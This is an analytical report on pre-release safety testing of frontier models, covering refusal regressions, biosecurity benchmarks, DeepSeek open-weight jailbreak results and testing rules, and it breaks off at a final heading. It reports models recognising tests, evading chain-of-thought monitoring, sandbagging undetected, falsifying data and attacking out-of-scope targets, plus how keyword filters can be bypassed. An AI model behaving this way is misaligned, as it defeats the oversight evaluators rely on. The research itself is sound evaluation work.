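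Lowering a model's refusal boundary can block a jailbreak without restoring the model's resistance to it. As a simplified example, suppose a model scores how dangerous each request is from 0 to 1 and refuses anything above 0.6. A request for help with a weapon scores 0.9, but a jailbreak reduces the score to 0.5, so the model helps. If the developer lowers the boundary to 0.45, the model refuses again. But the jailbreak still reduces the score by 0.4, and a stronger one that reduces it by 0.5 would get past the new boundary. The model would also start refusing harmless questions that score 0.5.

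Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals, so a regression between versions isn't surprising. Despite the regression, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than another company's model, Gemini 4 Neon, in Gray Swan's tests. Single attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons succeeded less than half as often against Astra.

In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the two models. This can be true despite the regression, because the claim covers not just the model but also the filters, account checks and monitoring. But someone who read only that sentence would probably assume that every part had improved, when one had got worse.

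### From first access to release

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated candidate launch configurations. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, and published a summary on 2 December, after customers had been using the model for two weeks.

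The early report mattered because if SecureBio had kept its findings for the final report, OpenAI would have had four days to change the model and SecureBio almost no time to test the change. The assessment was also longer than some earlier ones. In April, SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 for only eight days, and OpenAI's biological filtering was off throughout. Testing without the filtering is useful for studying a model, but it can't show how the filtered product behaves.

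SecureBio used four kinds of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra. Knowledge benchmarks contained difficult questions about biology and laboratory work, and agentic benchmarks consisted of long tasks for the model to carry out with tools. A refusal benchmark called BioTIER included both hazardous and harmless questions. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model directly to test its knowledge of dual-use work and check whether it would answer high-risk questions.

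OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. It also reviewed the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent testing.

### The same model with different safeguards

The variants SecureBio tested shared one checkpoint, a saved version of a model. Some had the full production safeguards, some had only the biological classifiers switched off, and an unreleased "railfree" variant had no biological safeguards at either level.

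The most important result came from one of the agentic benchmarks, which tests whether a model will carry out a hazardous biology task.

| Variant | Trained refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Off | Off | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | On | Off | 100% |
| Production safeguards (three configurations) | On | On | 100% |

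The first version refused almost no requests with the classifiers off. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this benchmark under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided the updated version, which also refused every request.

The 2.1% is more worrying because GPT-6.2 Astra was quite capable of giving the help that the first version failed to refuse. Its railfree variant scored 69.8% on the benchmark, close to the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant. Without a railfree variant to test, SecureBio would have had more trouble telling whether a model failed to complete a task because of its trained refusals or because it lacked the skill.

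However, not all of the other 97.9% of requests produced dangerous help. In some cases the model replaced the hazardous material in the request with something harmless and helped with that instead. This resembles a safe completion, and SecureBio accepts that it can reduce the direct risk. But the user might be able to apply the same help to the hazardous material. A grader that checked only whether the model had handled anything dangerous would have passed these responses, and one that counted only refusals would have failed them, but neither would have measured how much of the help also applied to the hazardous material.

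SecureBio's finding also differs from the regression OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI measured how well refusals withstand jailbreaks, while SecureBio found that the first version mostly failed to refuse in the first place. The two problems may share a cause, and adjusting the refusal boundary for high-risk requests could help with both. But SecureBio's summary doesn't link OpenAI's repair to that adjustment, so the jump from 2.1% to 100% shouldn't be read as a measure of recovered jailbreak resistance.

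### What a test of the product would have missed

Every variant with production safeguards refused every request on this benchmark throughout the assessment, even before the repair. An evaluator with access only to the finished product would have recorded a 100% refusal rate in both October and November and had no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses by itself and *f* the share that the filter blocks. If the two fail independently, the share that the product stops is

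*R* = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)

When the filter blocks everything, *f* = 1 and *R* = 1 for any value of *m*, so an outside tester can't distinguish a model that refuses 2.1% of requests from one that refuses all of them.

The two versions stop looking identical when the filter fails. Suppose an attacker finds a way to hide requests from the filter that works one time in ten but has no effect on the model. With the first version behind the filter, 9.8% of the attacker's requests would get through, compared with none for the updated version. A real jailbreak might well affect the model too, and the updated version would then stop fewer requests, but the attacker would still have to defeat both the filter and the model.

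SecureBio points out that an attacker could also reach the model without a filter, because a company may disable the classifiers for customers with trusted access. Vetted laboratories need some answers that the public shouldn't get, but some requests are too dangerous to answer even for them. With the classifiers off, the model itself has to refuse these, and the first version would have refused about one request in fifty on SecureBio's benchmark. Anyone who stole a login from such a laboratory would have had the same unfiltered access.

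Testing only with the classifiers off would have been misleading in the opposite direction. The 2% refusal rate for hazardous biology requests was accurate for one variant of GPT-6.2 Astra but badly wrong for the service OpenAI was about to sell. The UK AI Security Institute had to add a similar warning to its hacking tests of the same model, which it ran with the cyber safeguards disabled.

OpenAI might have noticed this weakness before launch without SecureBio's test, since it runs its own refusal tests on models without their filters. But it had given SecureBio a version with the weakness three weeks before the release, and it supplied the repaired one after SecureBio's report.

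### One repaired benchmark and a broader one

When OpenAI prepared the updated version, it knew which benchmark the first one had failed. The repair may have restored the model's caution about hazardous biology in general, or it may have taught the model to refuse this kind of task and little else. Either would produce a score of 100%. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need hazardous tasks that OpenAI hadn't heard about, and harmless tasks that resemble the hazardous ones, to check whether the model now refuses those too.

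BioTIER covers much more ground. PhD-level specialists wrote its 542 prompts, which SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) divides into three tiers of risk. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 144 prompts are harmless, though some come close to risky subjects, and a model should always answer them. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should discuss with verified researchers but not with the public. The remaining 249 are in the top tier, and a model should refuse them for everyone. SecureBio reports one score for refusing the dual-use and top-tier prompts and another for answering the harmless ones.

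GPT-6 Astra refused every request on the agentic benchmark with its classifiers off, but it failed to refuse 17.1% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts even with its safeguards in place. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that the best models refuse more than 90%, using both trained refusals and system-level safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's repaired score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the wider range of questions in BioTIER.

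The combined refusal score doesn't show how each model did on the most dangerous prompts, those in the top tier. If every prompt counts equally, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse about 68 of the 398 hazardous prompts. Depending on how many of those 68 were dual-use questions, it answered anywhere from none to more than a quarter of the top-tier prompts. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, with a refusal rate of 66.2%, could have refused every top-tier prompt. OpenAI and SecureBio may also disagree about which dual-use questions the public should be able to ask, so a lower score could reflect a different policy as well as a weaker safeguard. Separate scores for the two tiers would resolve much of this uncertainty.

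BioTIER scores can also change after release. SecureBio found that the same model may respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and it now runs the benchmark regularly. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' scores were flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Anthropic may have loosened a filter or changed the model. Either way, a customer relying on the earlier figure would have been misinformed within weeks. The refusals that SecureBio measured in GPT-6.2 Astra could change too, since OpenAI can change its filters at any time.

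### What the model knows about biology

A failed refusal can do more harm when the model is more capable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with its classifiers off, compared with 21.6% for human experts. It scored about the same on a revised test that makes shortcuts harder. Both scores were roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

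SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra remained highly capable but showed no distinct jump in biological ability. If its safeguards failed, it would be about as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, so no drop in ability offset the weaker refusals.

These knowledge scores leave out every question that the model refused. If a model refused 20 of 100 questions and got 49 of the other 80 right, its score would be 61% rather than 49%. Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring knowledge, but SecureBio warns that the scores don't describe the help available to users when the production safeguards are in place, since these would block many of the questions.

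OpenAI also used a railfree variant for a small experiment with two leading experts in pandemic science. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account. The experts tried to get non-public information about existing and new threats, using short, open-ended prompts like those someone without specialist knowledge might use when first looking for dangerous ideas. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons but published the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

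That is mildly reassuring about novices. But two experts are a very small sample, and skilled, persistent questioning would probably have gotten more out of the model than the simple prompts did. SecureBio's benchmarks also suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at solving well-defined problems than at thinking of new ones, and reproducing a known pathogen is a well-defined problem.

SecureBio's policy is to disclose which configurations it could use in each evaluation and to say publicly when it thinks its access was too limited to assess a model properly. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses whether they did, but it doesn't accept funding that depends on the results.

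### A model that recognises tests

All of these results come from tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra may behave differently when it does not recognize a situation as a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by looking for statements in the chain of thought, such as a remark that the task seems artificial. OpenAI reported in the GPT-6.2 system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which had already shown many.

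Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of its samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting the rate was 50.6%. Apollo saw little bad behaviour in its tests. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

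A rough calculation shows how much recognition could distort a result. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of the test cases and always behaves well in those, while in real use it never believes that it is in a test. If the failure rate in the test is *F*, the failure rate in use is

*F*<sub>use</sub> = *F* / (1 − *a*)

With Apollo's 50.6%, the failure rate in use would be about twice the measured one, which is unwelcome but manageable. If the model recognised 95% of the tests, the rate in use would be 20 times the measured one, and an apparently excellent result would mean very little. Perfect scores also become weaker evidence. Normally, 300 independent trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, but if the model recognised half of them, only 150 are informative and the bound doubles to about 2%.

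The true share could be higher than Apollo's figure, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and could do harder tasks with no visible reasoning. In one evaluation, telling GPT-6 Astra that its chain of thought was monitored could make it write a disproportionately short one. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. He infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, we can safely assume future Astra models will always recognise tests. The evidence does not establish "always", but the measured rates are best treated as minimums.

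Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, and often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. The institute couldn't tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed nothing was real, the exercises would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real company.

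The possibility that a model recognizes a test is a smaller problem for measuring refusals than for measuring alignment. A test of whether a model secretly cheats depends on the model treating the situation as real, while a jailbreak test mostly doesn't. If GPT-6.2 Astra refuses a prompt because it looks like something a red-teamer would write, it should also refuse the same prompt from a criminal. This inference is weaker for tests that look artificial in ways that real requests don't, such as a benchmark with an unusual layout or an agentic task in an obviously simulated laboratory. The updated version's 100% score comes from an agentic benchmark, so it is less certain to carry over to real use than a score on ordinary chat messages would be.

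Capability tests have the opposite weakness, because a model that recognises one might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Mowshowitz raises the possibility for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests, though he says he worries more about sandbagging in general than about these scores. Removing refusals from a score wouldn't correct for sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer is scored like any other mistake. SecureBio's summary contains no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged, and the model's mixed results have a simpler explanation, since models often improve on some tests and get worse on others.

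OpenAI's best response so far is to make tests out of real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' coding sessions and kept each conversation up to the last step. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol then each wrote a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. Astra's endings received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for Sol's. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, the reduction in flags was 57%, so openly expressed awareness can't explain the improvement.

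OpenAI also asked a model to pick out the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. It chose Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Testing biology safeguards by replaying conversations would be much harder, because employees' coding sessions hardly ever contain requests for help with a pathogen. Developers could replay flagged conversations from real users instead, but they would need ways to protect those users' privacy and to let outside evaluators check the results.

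## Safety claims for downloadable DeepSeek models

SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its filters only because OpenAI agreed to switch them off. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone can run them without DeepSeek's filters. A safety claim that is true of DeepSeek's own chat service may therefore be false of a downloaded copy of the same model.

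### What a download leaves behind

A downloaded model comes without the developer's filters, and its user can train away its refusals. NTIA, a US government agency that reviewed open-weight models in 2024, warned of this risk. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes downloadable models that never refuse. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident.

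A developer of an open-weight model could make a safety claim about its filtered service, about the weights as published, or about copies that other people have retrained. Good results for the service are no evidence that the published weights are safe, and good results for the published weights are weak evidence that retrained copies are safe.

### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

DeepSeek released R1, its first widely used reasoning model, in January 2025. Later that year, it published a safety evaluation with its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The evaluation tests R1 both alone and with the "risk control system" used on DeepSeek's official service.

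The risk control system first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and 11 safety standards to DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training. V3 checks whether R1's response breaks any of the standards, and the system then decides whether to retract the conversation. Like Anthropic's cascade, this saves computation but depends on the first stage, because harmful conversations that contain none of the keywords never reach V3.

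DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. For the jailbreak test, they combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o then labelled each response as unsafe, safe or a rejection. A safe response had to address the question and warn about the risks, so a flat refusal didn't count as safe. DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o's labels agreed with human judgements on more than 95% of a sample.

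| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Rejected, plain questions | Rejected, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
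| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |

Under jailbreaks, R1 without risk control gave unsafe responses 20 times as often as R1 with it. R1 without risk control also did much worse than V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, so reasoning training may have weakened refusals here too.

The figures for the other companies' models include any filters those companies use. Someone choosing between chat services should therefore compare o1's 12.1% with the 4.3% rate for DeepSeek's service. The downloaded model's rate, 85.9%, is the relevant comparison for judging what a criminal could do with a download.

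DeepSeek's service gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain questions, which is odd. The jailbreak templates may have contained more of the keywords, or they may have led R1 to write answers so blatant that V3 easily recognised them. The test was static, so an attacker who adapted to the filter would probably succeed more than 4.3% of the time.

DeepSeek also tested R1 on six public benchmarks and concluded that it was about as safe as other leading models. It gave separate results for only one of them, HarmBench, where R1's safety score fell from 89.3 with risk control to 35.0 without it. The average over all six fell by only nine points, so a reader who looked only at the average would miss most of the problem. DeepSeek attributes the poor HarmBench result to requests involving intellectual property, such as song lyrics, which are much less worrying than requests for weapons.

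Hiding the chain of thought raised R1's unfiltered HarmBench safety score from 35.0 to 58.0. Many of the failures were therefore only in the reasoning, which anyone who runs the weights can read.

DeepSeek's most direct claim about the downloadable model is that it has "a moderate level of safety". The company based this on 9,330 questions in 50 languages, on which R1 scored 74.2% without risk control. A safe response earned full marks, a rejection four fifths and an unsafe response nothing. The same formula can be applied to the jailbreak results in the table, where 12.2% of the responses from R1 alone were safe and 1.9% were rejections:

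12.2 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 13.7

So "moderate" is a fair description of how R1 responds to people who ask plainly, but not of how it responds to jailbreaks.

DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing such unflattering figures. It also printed the full instructions for V3's safety review and advised anyone building a service on R1 to add a similar system. But DeepSeek designed and ran these tests itself, and collected some of the benchmark results in April 2025, about three months after it released the weights.

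Outside researchers had found the same weakness much sooner. Within about two weeks of R1's release, a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 randomly chosen HarmBench requests. The program found a jailbreak for every request, which the team reported as a 100% attack success rate. According to their report, as quoted in Fortune (2025), other leading models showed at least partial resistance. Fifty requests is a small sample, but if the true rate were below 94%, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be less than 5%.

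### Huawei's retrained version

Open weights also let outsiders add refusals. In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they had retrained using 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek had no apparent involvement. (The name is confusing, because Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at China Unicom had already used it for a different model in March.)

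According to Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules*, the developers' main claim was that the model blocked nearly 100% of threats across 14 common types. Its success rate against jailbreaks, including role-play and encoded requests, was just over 40%.

If just over 40% of jailbreak attempts failed, nearly 60% succeeded, even before allowing for repeated attempts. The retrained model may be an improvement, since R1 alone gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts in DeepSeek's test. But the two tests used different prompts and scoring, so the difference between their results does not measure the improvement.

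The developers also define safety more broadly than most of the tests described so far. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, says the claim of near-perfect success is about preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before public release. Refusing to discuss politics would count as a success under these rules but as over-refusal under most others, so a buyer outside China can't treat the 100% as a measure of protection against misuse for weapons or fraud.

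Jackson also reports that the retrained model performed within 1% of R1 on capability benchmarks. This suggests that retraining did little damage to the model's abilities, but it doesn't show whether the model still answers harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

All of these results come from the developers. They posted the model on GitCode, a site for sharing code, so other researchers could check the results, but nobody outside the project seems to have published a replication. Even if the results are accurate, the retrained model protects only people who choose to use it, because someone who wants help with a crime can download the original R1 instead.

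### The US government's comparison

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

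NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate a margin of error, but a difference of 86 percentage points would be convincing even in a small test. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges for public jailbreak prompts, saying that DeepSeek's models complied 95% to 100% of the time and the American ones 5% to 12%.

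TechRepublic also says that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' services. This can be true of only some of the models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4. CAISI presumably reached those three through their developers' services, which may add filters. Like Artificial Analysis's ranking, the comparison may therefore mix filtered and unfiltered models, which may exaggerate the difference in how well the companies trained their models to refuse.

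The exception is gpt-oss, an open-weight model. If CAISI included it in the jailbreak test and ran it without a filter, its compliance rate was at most about 12%. The gpt-oss models also ranked among the safest in Li and colleagues' comparison of open models. A developer can therefore train a downloadable model to resist common jailbreaks, at least until someone retrains it, so R1's weakness is not an unavoidable result of publishing weights.

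Political bias is unlikely to explain the US government's result, because DeepSeek got a similar figure, 85.9%, when it tested R1, a closely related model, without risk control. The government did have an interest in the result, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

### Chinese tests of the newer models

Two Chinese groups tested DeepSeek's newer models in the autumn of 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models on several safety tests. DeepSeek did not give Fangcun money, free computing or special access.

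This result doesn't show that V4.1 Flash resists jailbreaks better than its predecessors. Fangcun mainly tested whether the model, working as an agent, would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people. A model can become less likely to do these things and still give harmful help to a user who asks in the right way. Vals AI (2026) lists V4.1 Flash as open-weight, but Fangcun tested it through DeepSeek's public service, and a downloaded copy would lack any protection that the service adds. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

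The second group did test jailbreaks. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to assess V4 Pro 0813, a model DeepSeek had released in August. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek agreed to the fee in advance and had no power to revise or veto the findings.

Concordia compared V4 Pro 0813 with the April version of the same model, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attacks. Concordia found that the August version was substantially safer than the April one and, with guardrails on, at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

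Under adaptive jailbreak attacks, however, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of harm. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. These ranges don't show which gain goes with which fall, so the remaining loss in each area can't be calculated from them.

The risk control system in DeepSeek's 2025 test cut the rate of unsafe responses to jailbreaks by about 82 percentage points, far more than the best gain Concordia measured. The two tests used different models, filters and scoring, but the type of attack probably explains much of the gap. DeepSeek used templates written in advance, while Concordia's attacks were adaptive. A company that puts a filter in front of a DeepSeek model should expect something closer to Concordia's result if some of its users are determined attackers.

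It is also hard to judge how much DeepSeek's trained refusals have improved since R1. Jailbreaks raised R1's rate of unsafe responses by about 61 percentage points, which is within the range of V4 Pro's losses, but V4 Pro faced harder attacks. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that FAR.AI, another outside group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

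### Whether openness makes up for the lost control

Critics of open-weight releases argue that mistakes are permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, points out that developers can't recall a model once they release it. Anthropic could disable Claude Fable 5 for every customer within days of its launch and bring it back with a new classifier. DeepSeek can publish a safer V4 Pro, as it did in August, but it can't make anyone delete the April version. The large improvement Concordia found therefore helps companies that upgrade but makes little difference to an attacker who already has the older weights.

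Some critics want governments to intervene before models are released. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that US reviews of AI risk should cover open-weight models, and that a ban on those that fail could apply to the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. It acknowledges that US law can't easily be enforced against facilities abroad and proposes cooperation with China. Such a ban would probably keep most ordinary users away from a dangerous model, but it would do much less to stop a criminal group with its own computers and a saved copy.

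People can also get around the safeguards of closed models, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed and NTIA acknowledged. Defenders of open weights can cite this as a good reason not to treat closed models as safe. But the failures aren't equivalent, because a closed model's developer can block a reported jailbreak and ban the account that used it, while someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model never has to jailbreak it again.

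Outside scrutiny is a stronger argument for openness. Yong and Bach could trace how a model's reasoning led it to comply instead of refusing, and Yin and colleagues could find the attention heads involved, because both had access to the weights. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models without filters, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat such a test on the same weights. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, which its developer may change or withdraw at any time. NTIA lists other benefits, including wider participation in AI research, less market concentration, and the ability to use a model without sharing private data.

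Defenders also point out that users can add their own filters. Concordia's results support this, and DeepSeek has published instructions that others can copy. If a hospital runs V4 Pro for its staff, for example, a good filter can stop an employee from misusing it. But an attacker who runs the model themselves won't install one. User-run filters therefore address concerns about businesses that host open models, but not the critics' main concern.

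How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas it tested. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST estimated that the leading American models were about eight months ahead of the leading Chinese ones. If that gap persists, strong safeguards on closed models may limit access to a new dangerous capability for only about eight months before a downloadable model has it too.

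The Centre for Future Generations proposes a middle position, in which evaluators assess the risks of an open-weight model at its level of capability, then decide whether it is safe to release under current conditions or needs more safeguards. V4 Pro might pass because its capabilities are limited. A more capable successor that is equally vulnerable to jailbreaks might fail, and its developer would have to find that out before publishing the weights.

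## What independent testing before release should require

A requirement to test models before release has to specify what the test covers, who runs it and what happens if a model fails. By December 2026, a British government institute, a group of evaluators, the EU and the White House had each produced rules or advice on outside testing. These rules and advice mostly let developers decide how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough.

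### The UK's principles and example safety case

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps for developers. A company whose usage policy forbids malicious hacking, for example, would first turn that ban into a requirement that its safeguards stop users from getting help with such hacking. It would also state which attackers it has in mind and anything it assumes about them.

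The company would then list its safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out and those that keep other protections working after launch. Next it would collect evidence from red teaming, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of this evidence or assess the company's. The company would also plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Finally, it would write down why the evidence and the plan are enough.

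This is good advice, but companies don't have to follow it. A company could also follow all of it and still release a model with weak safeguards, because it decides what its safeguards must achieve and whether they do. The institute encourages companies to show the written justification to outside critics and sees value in publishing a redacted version, but it can't require either.

In May 2025, the institute added an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces it as a way to make test results more useful for decisions. In the example, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards, then estimates how far that effort would reduce misuse. A much simplified version of the second step is

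*H* = *N* × *a* × *u*

where *N* is the number of people who would try to misuse the model in a year, *a* is the share who would keep going until they got past the safeguards, and *u* is the chance that the model's help then leads to serious harm. Suppose that *N* is 200 and *u* is 1%. If a jailbreak takes an hour and half of the people persist, the expected number of serious harms is 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 a year. If it takes 40 hours and only 5% persist, the number falls to 0.1.

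Testers can measure how many hours a jailbreak takes, but nobody has good data on how many people would persist that long. The estimate also fails if the first successful attacker shares the jailbreak. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to write down its guesses, and critics can then challenge them.

### AEF-1

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers. SecureBio, which used it when testing GPT-6.2 Astra, describes it as a standard for transparent independent assessments. SecureBio aims to follow it alongside the forum's guidelines and its own published principles. Its full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes its own review of the assessment against AEF-1, which shows readers how SecureBio judges its work but isn't an independent check.

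AEF-1 applies to evaluators who choose to adopt it. They can't use it to force a developer to switch off its filters or grant another week of access, but they can tell readers when a developer refuses. An assessment could also be transparent about a model that failed every test, so a mention of AEF-1 doesn't mean the model is safe.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a related standard for developers' own reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Two of the paper's eight authors work at SecureBio, and others work at the evaluator METR. It makes sense for evaluators to help write the standards because they know which conditions make a test worthwhile. They also benefit from rules that increase demand for their work, which is a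 reason to involve others too.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties apply whether or not they sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed the systemic-risk duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

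Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions. A company can skip the assessment if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it can't find an evaluator after "reasonable efforts". The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules. Their access may include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

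The code also has rules about the decision to release a model. A company must define measurable levels of risk in advance and explain which it considers acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, partly in case someone gets around its safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or improve the safeguards and assess it again. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. But each company sets its own acceptable level, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally vulnerable models.

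Each company sends the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which would help an official notice if a grader counted empty answers as dangerous. The company must also explain how it chose its outside evaluator, or why it had none.

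Other rules protect evaluators who study a model after its launch. Companies must give an "adequate number" of these evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Companies can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are valuable because an evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to soften bad news.

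According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement will depend on having enough people who can tell a good jailbreak test from a bad one. The code's lead drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

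### The White House Accord

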